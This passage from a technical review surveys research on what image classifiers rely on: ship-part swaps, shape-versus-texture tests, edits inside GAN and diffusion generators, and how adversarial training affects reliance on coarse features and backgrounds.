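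The networks might also have memorised the two planted hulls. In a separate run, Mohammad and Younis swapped in a third hull that the networks had never seen. This changed 23% of answers under ordinary training and 12% under DFR, compared with 79% and 8% when the planted hulls were exchanged. The third hull still changed more answers under ordinary training than under DFR, but much of the effect was specific to the hulls the networks had learned.

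### What the hull does in ordinary photographs

Mohammad and Younis put a hull from another type of ship under a ship's own superstructure in 476 pairs. The classifier gave the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases. Replacing the hull can therefore make the classifier miss the correct type without making it choose the new hull's type, so the hull's 46% share does not mean that the hull determines nearly half of the answers.

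The conflict slightly favors the original type, because the image also keeps the original ship's outline and background. In a related test on 400 pairs, the classifier still predicted the original type 39% of the time when the ship kept its hull but got a different superstructure. The original outline and background may have contributed to that result too.

Mohammad and Younis then tested whether debiasing, training meant to reduce reliance on a shortcut, lowers the hull share. They used five methods that don't need shortcut labels, since the photographs have none for the hull. Three of these (JTT, LfF and AFR) give more weight to training pictures that are hard for another network. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels. Hull randomisation swaps the hull in about half of the training pictures and keeps the label. None of the five detectably reduced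 the hull share. On the ships in this test, the share was 39% after ordinary training, and the average changes ranged from +0.2 to +2.2 points. The test could detect changes of about 4 points, so smaller reductions remain possible.

Mohammad and Younis conclude that a method must be able to target the shortcut, and in their planted tests this required group labels. Hull randomisation targets the hull directly but still failed, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. It may have failed because half of the training pictures kept their own hulls, so the hull still helped to predict the type. It is also unclear whether the hull share should fall, because some hulls may be characteristic of their type.

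Training with swapped backgrounds raised the hull share by 6.9 points. It also meant that swapping a single cell could change the answer for 73% of ships, up from 51% under ordinary training. Teaching a network to ignore the background may therefore lead it to rely on another unintended feature instead, which tests that edit only backgrounds would miss.

### Where part swaps work

The method needs objects with a few named parts that every example has, and a way to match each part between photographs. Ships seen from the side meet these conditions, and so do cars. On a set of 196 car models, using five parts instead of six cells, the roof and windows had a corrected influence of 0.48, the front of the car 0.04, and the wheels about zero. The method does not suit animals, people and most ImageNet categories, because they bend or appear from too many angles. The number of combinations doubles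 with each added part, so testing them all is practical only up to about eight parts.

The ship composites are not photorealistic, and a clash between parts from different ship types could itself affect which type the classifier predicts. Mohammad and Younis trust the direction of a comparison but not a difference of 3 to 5 points.

Each swapped cell also keeps the original outline, so swaps can't show whether the classifier recognises a ship by its silhouette. A cell's influence could come from the shape of a crane inside it or from the colour of the paint, and separating these requires edits to shape and texture.

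### Images whose shape and texture disagree

The best-known experiment on this question is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

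They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, in 16 categories. The textures were close-ups of skin or fur, or crowds of one object, such as rows of bottles. Participants saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The result is a ratio:

shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

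The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and attributed this to the training data. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to 81%.

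In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out two problems with these images. Style transfer carries over colours and small contours as well as texture. It also covers the background, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. A control by Geirhos and colleagues supports this second concern. When they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the surroundings white, the networks were less biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the icons, which were silhouettes, encouraged people to choose by shape.

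The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so very different classifiers can get the same score. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of one classifier that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that matches them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the answers matched the shape in only 4% of images and the texture in 21%, so about 75% matched neither.

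### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature in a photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. The result is relative accuracy:

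relative accuracy = accuracy after suppression / accuracy on the original pictures

For tests with different numbers of categories, they first subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both figures.

They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. Some of the results were:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
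|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 had a mean relative accuracy of 0.62 with texture suppressed and 0.24 with local shape suppressed. Suppressing local shape lowered accuracy more than suppressing texture did in 88% of the categories. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

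The comparison between 0.62 and 0.24 depends on how strongly each method suppresses the feature it targets. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter would probably have lowered the 0.62, but it would also have damaged the shape. The two figures therefore don't show that shape matters more than texture when both are weakened equally.

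Shuffling also adds lines between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91% and 35%. Losing shape therefore does reduce accuracy, but the lines account for nearly half of the ResNet-50's drop and much less of ConvNeXtV2's. Part of the two models' apparent difference in reliance on local shape comes from their different sensitivity to the lines, though the lines also interrupt some contours.

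### Why the two tests can give opposite answers

Even with perfect edits, a classifier could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier adds separate scores for shape and texture. A cat's shape gives 4 points to "cat" and 1 to "fox". Its fur gives 6 to "cat" and 7 to "fox", since both animals are furry. Elephant skin gives 6 to "elephant". The classifier would then label a cat shape with elephant skin "elephant", by 6 points to 4. In an ordinary cat photograph, though, removing the shape score would change the label from "cat" to "fox", while removing the fur score would not change it.

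| Picture | Cat | Fox | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10 | 8 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with texture removed | 4 | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 6 | 7 | 0 | fox |
| Cat's shape with elephant skin | 4 | 1 | 6 | elephant |

The suppression test shows that the classifier relies on shape and not on texture, because only removing the shape changes the answer. The conflict test shows a texture bias, because the elephant skin outweighs the cat's shape. Texture gives more points, but shape separates a cat from a fox.

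Suppressing a feature tests whether the classifier can still recognize the object without it. Putting two features in conflict, so that they point to different categories, tests which one has more effect on the prediction. Blank and misleading backgrounds differ in a similar way, and a classifier that does well on a blank background may fail on a misleading one. Suppression is the more relevant test for predicting errors on blurred photographs, which lack fine texture, while conflict is more relevant for a cow painted with zebra stripes.

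Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count rows of bottles as texture, but Burgert and colleagues count the contours of each bottle as local shape, and suggest that the original experiment may have detected reliance on local shape.

### How networks differ

Modern training raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy under local shape suppression from 28% to 62%, about the same as the vision transformer's. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also traced texture bias mainly to training objectives and how training images were altered. Architecture or size may still matter, since EfficientNet remained at 24% despite modern training.

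CLIP came closest to people in the two shape tests and the texture test, and EfficientNet came closest in the colour test. CLIP may have a low loss under shape suppression because it is good at using the remaining features, not because it is poor at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests shape recognition more directly. It uses a diffusion model to make sets of 16 square pieces that show one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A classifier scores only if it identifies both objects. Both images contain the same pieces, so the classifier has to use their arrangement to tell the objects apart.

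Among 86 models, those trained to match images with text and those trained on images without labels did best. A vision transformer trained on labels identified both objects in 23.6% of pairs, while one of the same size trained with SigLIP identified both in 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Models trained to match images with text can therefore use arrangement well when a task requires it, but lose little accuracy when shuffling destroys it.

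This test also shows why a higher shape bias can be misleading. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised the shape bias considerably, but Doshi and colleagues found little or no improvement on the rearranged pieces. Kim and colleagues found something similar for adversarial training when they tested shape and texture separately. Their shape images show white contours on black, and their texture images show shuffled patches from inside the object. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct category, so second place earns 0.5. Under the strongest adversarial training of one kind, ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images rose from 22% to 74%, although the network had not become better at recognising shapes. Its shape score fell from 0.56 to 0.53, and its texture score fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

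The ordinary ResNet-50's nearly equal scores also contrast with its 78% texture bias on the conflict images. But Kim and colleagues tested shape on ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and texture on ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The scores therefore measure how well each feature works alone in the categories where it is most informative, not which one the network relies on for an ordinary cat.

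*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to label-supervised training makes a model's answers match the shape more often on conflict images. This is consistent with the results for image–text models, but the shift could again come from weaker use of texture.

### How kinds of image differ

The features a network relies on also depend on what it classifies. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Local shape mattered most for everyday photographs. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which often helps with diagnosis in skin and tissue images but is absent from chest X-rays. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, probably because categories such as farmland and residential areas are repeating patterns with no fixed outline.

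ImageNet had similar exceptions, including zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall. These categories have distinctive surface patterns and depended unusually little on local shape. Pretraining on ImageNet made the aerial and satellite networks less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape, even though the final task was the same.

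## Coarse and fine edits made inside an image generator

Shuffling and smoothing change a finished photograph, but an image generator also allows edits while it is producing the image. The stage at which an edit is made affects how large the change is. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues used this to make coarse and fine edits with one method and compare their effects on the same classifiers. They found that adversarial training, which helps classifiers withstand small changes to pixels, made them easier to mislead with coarse edits.

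### Why layers correspond to scales

A generator is a chain of layers. Each layer is a set of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. In a face generator that Dunn and colleagues also tested, the activations form a 4 × 4 grid at the start of the chain and a 512 × 512 grid near the end. An early activation therefore affects a large region of the picture, and the later layers add matching edges and textures. A change near the end can alter an object's surface but can't move the object.

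*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the StyleGAN generator, demonstrates this by mixing two faces. When the middle layers (those with 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids) take their settings from face B and the other layers take theirs from face A, the result has B's hairstyle but A's pose, face shape and glasses.

### Searching for the smallest edit

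For their main experiments, Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of any chosen ImageNet category. They treated it as a chain of 18 layers. Normally, layer i computes its activations a_i from those of the previous layer, starting from a_0 = z. The edited version adds a change:

a_i = g_i(a_(i−1)) + σ_i × p_i

g_i is the layer's usual computation, p_i holds one number for each neuron, and σ_i is the standard deviation of each neuron's activation across many pictures. Scaling by σ_i matters because a change of 0.5 is very large for a neuron that normally varies between −0.1 and 0.1 but moderate for one that varies between −1 and 1. The program changes only the first six layers for a coarse edit and only the last six for a fine edit.

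The search tries to make the classifier give a particular wrong label t, picked at random in advance. It lowers this loss:

loss = highest score of any category − score of t

If "volcano" scores 12 and "goldfish" scores 3, the loss is 9. It reaches 0 when "goldfish" has the highest score. At each step, the program computes how a slight change to each number in p would affect the loss, then adjusts them all to lower the loss.

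Nothing in the loss requires the picture to remain a volcano. Dunn and colleagues instead assume that a small enough edit will preserve the category, and limit its size:

size = √(sum of the squares of all the numbers in p)

The limit starts at 1. After each step, the program multiplies it by 1.03 and adds 0.1, until the classifier gives the label t. The final size is the result for that picture. A search took on the order of 100 steps and about a minute.

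In the volcano example, the search changed all 18 layers until the classifier's output was "goldfish". It darkened the sky, added lava and rocks, slightly flattened the volcano's curve, and altered the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud. None of these changes has an obvious connection with goldfish.

### Four classifiers and five judges

Two of the four classifiers, a ResNet50 and the more accurate EfficientNet-B4, had ordinary training. The other two were ResNet50s with adversarial training. One, from Engstrom and colleagues, was trained on images whose pixel changes had a limited total size. The other, called "Fast", was trained on images in which each pixel value changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

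The program discarded any generated picture that the classifier already got wrong. Five people then voted on whether each remaining picture showed the intended category, and rejected a little over a quarter of them. The judges who had accepted the unedited picture also voted on the edited one. Each average below rests on roughly 95 to 160 pictures:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
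|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, adversarial (Engstrom) | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarial ("Fast") | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

A larger number means that the classifier withstood a larger edit. In the coarse column, misleading the ordinary ResNet50 takes an edit of size 89, while misleading the Engstrom version takes one of only 33. In the fine column, the figures are 7.4 for the ordinary network and 141 for the Engstrom version. Adversarial training therefore made the network much harder to mislead with fine edits and easier to mislead with coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues once call the sizes that the adversarially trained networks needed for fine edits "lower", but this must be a slip, since their table and graphs both show higher sizes.

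These figures can be compared only within a column. The 89 and 7.4 in the ordinary ResNet50's row do not show that it relies more on fine features than on coarse ones, because the two groups of layers have different numbers of neurons. In the face generator, the first layer has 8,192 activations and the last full layer has more than 8 million. Edits of the same size can produce very different pictures at different layers, since an edit of size 33 could move one neuron by 33 standard deviations, 1,089 neurons by one standard deviation each, or about 109,000 neurons by a tenth.

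Adversarial training raised the edit size needed to mislead the ResNet50 in the middle column from 4.2 to about 21, so the model became easier to mislead only through the first six layers. Misleading EfficientNet took larger edits than misleading the ordinary ResNet50 in every column, which shows that a classifier can improve at one scale without getting worse at another.

### Did adversarial training increase reliance on coarse features?

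Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers depend mainly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore these, so it has to depend on coarse features, some of which may also be unreliable. This explanation fits the table, but another fits it equally well.

The size of the edit needed depends on two things:

size needed ≈ lead of the correct category ÷ fall in that lead per unit of edit

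In an invented example, an ordinary classifier scores "volcano" 12 points above "goldfish", with 4 points from coarse features, such as the cone, and 8 from fine ones, such as the texture of the rock. Adversarial training cuts the fine contribution to 1 point, which reduces the lead to 5. If a coarse edit lowers the lead by 0.1 per unit in both classifiers, erasing the lead takes an edit of size 120 in the ordinary classifier and 50 in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier is easier to mislead with coarse edits because its fine features contribute less, even though it relies on coarse features no more than before.

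The accuracies also suggest this. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by about 18 to 21 points, and less accurate classifiers probably have smaller leads. In the coarse column, the four classifiers are in the same order as their accuracies, although four is too few to establish a pattern. Reporting each picture's lead before the edit, or comparing classifiers with equal accuracy, would help to separate the two explanations.

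An experiment on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, comes close to such a comparison. Both classifiers were about 98 to 99% accurate. Adversarial training still helped against fine edits but made no difference against coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues attribute this to the digits being so simple that their coarse and fine features differ little. One would also expect this result if the loss of accuracy caused much of the effect on ImageNet.

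Other methods provide some support for the original result. Dunn and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained classifiers were worse at handling artificial fog and broad wave patterns. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raises shape bias without improving shape recognition. This fits both explanations, since a classifier that loses texture will follow shape more often even if it uses shape no better.

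### What the sizes leave out

The search looks for the easiest way to reach a wrong answer, so it measures a worst case. A classifier might withstand nearly every coarse edit of size 33 and still fail on the one the search finds. The experiment has no control edit, such as random changes of the same size at the same layers, to show how a typical edit affects the answer. As with the worst backgrounds in ImageNet-9, the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

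The search also doesn't find the true minimum. Any edit to the middle six layers is allowed when all 18 can be edited, so the smallest edit for all layers can't be larger than the smallest for the middle six. But for three of the classifiers, the average edit sizes are about 35 or 36 with all layers editable and about 21 or 22 with only the middle six. The pictures differ slightly between the columns, but not enough to explain the gap.

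The rising limit may contribute to the gap, because it makes the result depend on how quickly the search succeeds. By the rule above, the limit reaches 33 after about 72 steps and 89 after about 104. A classifier that gives the search clearer directions would therefore seem less robust, even if its nearest wrong answer were no closer. This could affect the comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although it doesn't readily explain why their order reverses for fine edits.

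Coarse edits can also change the object and its surroundings together, as with the volcano, so the coarse column can't show whether adversarial training changed how much the classifier relies on the background. The results in that column could equally reflect a change in how the classifier uses the object's outline or pose.

Finally, the edits can include only variation that the generator has learned. GANs often miss some of the variation in their training photographs, a fault known as mode dropping. If BigGAN never generates volcanoes in snow, the search can't reveal that a classifier misidentifies them. Dunn and colleagues therefore recommend the method as one test among several.

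### Finding faults planted in a classifier

In a follow-up, *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) tested whether coarse edits could reveal a known fault. They retrained classifiers to tell two similar categories apart by an irrelevant feature. In one training set, every picture of a palace or castle had the label "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy.

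For each of eight planted faults, they made 200 edits, half in each direction, using only the first six layers. The search aimed only at the wrong label and had no information about the fault. The researchers then counted how often the planted feature had visibly changed in the expected direction:

| Categories | Planted feature | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp / volcano | strong / weak colours | 94% | 88% |
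| Palace / castle | clear / cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf / husky | snow / grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange / lemon | leaves / no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screen / monitor | switched on / off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd / golden retriever | tongue in / out | 25% | 34% |
| Screwdriver / ballpoint pen | direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug / cup | handle on right / left | 15% | 16% |

The method worked best for features that covered much of the picture, such as the colours or the sky, and worst for the direction of an object. The low rates may mean that the classifier had learned something other than the intended fault, or that the generator rarely makes the necessary change. Dunn and colleagues think the generator explains the 11% for lemons, since it seldom draws lemons with leaves. The dog's tongue shows that the first six layers also control some small features.

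The table doesn't give the same count for classifiers without the planted fault. If real photographs of castles tend to have cloudier skies, an edit from "palace" to "castle" might add clouds whichever classifier is being tested. The researchers made edits for the same pairs of categories with an unmodified EfficientNet-B4 and found at least 200 failures for each pair. They report finding no simple fault of the planted kind in these failures, but they give no percentages. They also judged the pictures themselves, knowing which fault to look for.

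The second part of the study tested whether pictures that misled one classifier also misled the two adversarially trained ResNet50s. When the pictures were designed to mislead EfficientNet-B4, the two networks were 56% and 53% accurate on those with small pixel changes, and 27% and 24% accurate on those with coarse edits. The differences were smaller for pictures designed to mislead an ordinary ResNet50: one network was 36% accurate on small pixel changes and 25% on coarse edits, and the other was 32% and 22% accurate. (The limit used to train the Engstrom network is given as 3 in the 2021 paper but 0.3 in the 2020 paper.)

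Some of this difference may come from edits that changed the object. People judged that only about 80% of edited pictures kept their original label, and a classifier that correctly recognises the new object in the other 20% is counted as wrong. If all of that 20% counted as errors and the networks did equally well on the rest, accuracy would fall from 36% to 29% and from 56% to 45%. Changed labels could account for most of the gap on the ResNet50 pictures but well under half of the gap on the EfficientNet pictures.

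The test supports the claim that adversarial training doesn't protect against coarse edits. It doesn't show that such training makes a classifier worse, because no separate classifier with ordinary training was tested on the same pictures.

### Later tests that edit by layer

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, also edited pictures inside a generator, StyleGAN, and divided its 18 layers into the same three groups. StyleGAN has "style" settings, which mostly control larger features, and "noise" settings, which control small details. In one test, they used a ResNet-50 that averages its answers over noisy copies of a picture, which guarantees that some small pixel changes can't alter the answer. Its accuracy was 63.1% on unedited pictures, 37.8% after noise edits and 21.7% after style edits. Protection against pixel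 changes therefore helped little with coarser edits, but there is no matching result for an ordinary ResNet-50 to show whether it did harm.

In their main experiment, a scene classifier with ordinary training got none of the edited pictures right, and one with adversarial training on pixel changes got 6.3% right. This is a slight improvement, whereas Dunn and colleagues found a decline. But the edits came from several layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the coarse ones.

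Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a classifier on generator edits at many scales. Its accuracy on unedited pictures rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, and it classified 78.4% of generator-edited pictures correctly. Under pixel changes that it had never trained on, it was 39.4% accurate, compared with 56.7% for the classifier trained on those changes. A classifier can therefore become more resistant to fine changes without becoming less resistant to coarse ones, at least when it trains on both.

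More recent tests have mostly used layers to find failures rather than to compare scales. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, mix the settings of two StyleGAN pictures, with a separate weight for each layer:

new setting = κ × setting of the original + (1 − κ) × setting of the other picture

The generator's first three layers control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and smaller structures, and the last ones mainly control colour. A search adjusts the weights until the classifier gives two categories about equal probability. On ten ImageNet categories of fish and birds, participants recognised the original category in only 18.8% of the resulting pictures and the second category in 6.4%. Near-equal probabilities for such a picture aren't necessarily a classifier error, because most people couldn't see either category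 in it.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, made such pictures easier to recognise by moving the generator's settings towards their average, a technique called truncation:

w′ = w_average + ψ × (w − w_average)

A smaller truncation parameter ψ gives a more typical picture. With ψ = 1, which leaves the settings unchanged, two judges accepted 11 of 25 edited digits as valid. With ψ = 0.6 they accepted 20, but the accepted pictures were less varied. Using truncation to keep labels valid can therefore make the generator omit even more variation. Truncation can also be limited to the early layers, but the researchers left a comparison between layers to future work.

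In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, the closest recent work to the original question, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) change one StyleGAN channel at a time. A channel is a single setting within a layer, and it often controls one recognisable feature. They then use a model that can describe images to judge whether the feature matters to the task. They call a feature spurious if it doesn't matter to the task but changing it shifts the classifier's logit by more than a set threshold. In a test of whether a person was wearing glasses, changing the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes changed its answer.

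Chen and colleagues report that convolutional networks with full fine-tuning tended to rely on local cues, such as traits that often appear together, while transformers trained with weaker supervision relied more on global features, such as the surroundings. The two groups differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't show which explains the difference in cues. The channels are also not fully independent, so changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows.

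*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers ten classifiers, but it measures the number and variety of failures a search finds, not the scale of the edits. No published study appears to repeat the 2020 experiment on current classifiers, testing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network with coarse and fine edits. The evidence that adversarial training makes coarse edits more effective therefore still comes mainly from three ResNet50s and one generator.

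### Using the noise level instead of a layer

Diffusion models have no direct equivalent of BigGAN's early and late layers, because the whole network runs at every denoising step. But, as in ImageNet-E, the amount of noise added to a photograph before denoising affects the scale of the change. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) measured this effect on ImageNet photographs, with noise levels from 0 to T, where T leaves only noise.

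With a little noise, the model redrew only details, such as a leopard's eyes. At around T/2, the category suddenly changed. Some small features of the original survived beyond this point and became part of a different object. One wolf had eyes, a nose and ears like the leopard's, and one sofa had armrests shaped like a car's headlights.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured the change by comparing a ConvNeXt classifier's activations before and after the edit, using 10,000 photographs. Activations in the early layers, which respond to local details, changed first and gradually. The final scores changed little at first and then abruptly. Beyond this transition, the two pictures were most similar in their early-layer activations.

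A simple model of images accounts for this pattern. The category determines a few large parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the finest details. Different sets of details can represent the same part. When noise hides some details, the rest still identify the category, until too few remain and the accuracy of the best guess drops sharply. Individual details have no such threshold, so the chance of recovering them falls smoothly. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) later found that details change together in groups, and that the groups are largest near the transition.

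The transition limits how useful the noise level is for controlling edits in classifier tests. Below it, more noise produces larger edits that usually preserve the label. Close to it, the object itself may have changed, so a new answer from the classifier may be correct. A test with coarse edits would therefore need a mask to protect the object, as in ImageNet-E, or people to check the labels. The exact position of the transition depends on the measure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places it at about 0.6 to 0.7 T, using the numbers that CLIP assigns to each picture.

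Recent diffusion methods mostly control edits in other ways. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the prompt or the noise gives testers too little control over the result, so they train a small additional network for each picture to steer the diffusion model towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. *FiRe* (2026), which edits a picture until the classifier's answer changes, keeps the noise level fixed because a changing level makes it hard to balance meaningful edits with control over where they occur.

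## What theory predicts about reliance on backgrounds

Dunn and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers easier to mislead with coarse edits, but those edits could change the object and its background together. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied the background separately in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They used a simple mathematical model to show why adversarial training might increase reliance on the background, then tested the prediction on existing networks.

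### How adversarial training can favour the background

The model is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of numerical features. Core features describe the object and determine the correct output, apart from some random noise. Spurious features, such as those of the background, correlate with the core features but add no information about the correct output once the core features are known. Ordinary training with unlimited data therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

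In adversarial training, an attacker alters the features within a budget ε. The effect depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the alteration. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the features, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change. The largest error the attacker can cause is:

largest error = |error without an attack| + ε × ‖w‖

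Here ‖w‖ measures the size of the model's weights. It is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the square root of the sum of squared weights for ℓ2, and the sum of absolute weights for ℓ∞. Training minimises the average square of this largest error, so it favours small weights, by the relevant measure, as well as accuracy.

In an invented example, a background feature always equals the object feature. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each, and its output on unaltered images is the same. An attacker with a budget of 1 can shift that output by these amounts:

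| Norm | Weight on the object only | Weight shared with the background |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight between both features helps under ℓ1 and ℓ2 because the attacker has to divide the budget between them or leave one intact. It doesn't help under ℓ∞ because the attacker can change both by the full amount.

The scale of the background feature can change the ℓ∞ result. If its values are three times as large as the object's, a weight of one third produces the same output, and the attacker can shift that output only one third as far. Relying on the background is then safer than relying on the object. Real backgrounds match the object imperfectly, so relying on them loses some accuracy on unaltered images, but the added robustness can be worth that loss when the attack budget is larger.

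Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the budget. Under ℓ∞, it did so only when they enlarged those features. When they disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

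### Twenty adversarially trained networks

The 2022 tests compared ordinary ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with 20 adversarially trained versions, ten for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Four of the five datasets separate the object, or the image regions that define it, from the rest of the picture:

| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than with ordinary training | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 networks |
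| Waterbirds: larger loss on unusual backgrounds | 10 of 10 networks | 6 of 10 networks |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | fell | fell |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to core regions | fell | did not fall |

On ImageNet-9, replacing same-class backgrounds with random ones reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% and that of the version with the strongest ℓ2 training by 18.9%. These drops are relative to each network's own accuracy, which partly adjusts for the second network being weaker overall (56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8%).

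The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, contains photographs that people took in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than expected from their lower ImageNet accuracy. They did not lose extra accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur but keeps the usual link between objects and backgrounds. This supports the prediction, although an unusual viewpoint also changes how the object looks.

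The weaker results for ℓ∞ also fit the theory, but the explanation for Salient ImageNet-1M is only a conjecture. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that background features have a smaller scale there because the task has 1,000 categories, so a small change to a background can make it suit a different category. They did not measure the scale. In some tests on a wider ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training even left a smaller background gap than ordinary training did. The linear model can't explain this, because in that model ordinary training already gives the background no weight.

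Another experiment tested whether a spurious feature could protect against attacks. The researchers tinted most pictures in five categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, red and most pictures in the other five green, then trained ResNet-18s on them in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint matched the category, the better the networks withstood pixel attacks on test pictures with the same pattern of tints. The tint reduced a vulnerability that earlier researchers had blamed on spurious features.

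These results narrow the finding from generator layers. They link adversarial training, especially with ℓ2 limits, to greater reliance on backgrounds, but provide no evidence about other coarse features, such as an object's outline or pose.

### Adding up the evidence

Moayeri and colleagues' model treats the background as one kind of evidence, but a photograph often contains several shortcuts. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses how they combine in a linear classifier with two categories. The analysis underlies PEEL, a training method that uses edited images to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Each feature points to either the correct category or the wrong one, and has a weight of evidence:

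weight = log(share of training images where it points to the correct category / share where it points to the wrong one)

With natural logarithms, a feature that is right in 95% of training images has a weight of about 3. A feature that is right in 88% has a weight of 2, and one that is right in 82% has a weight of 1.5.

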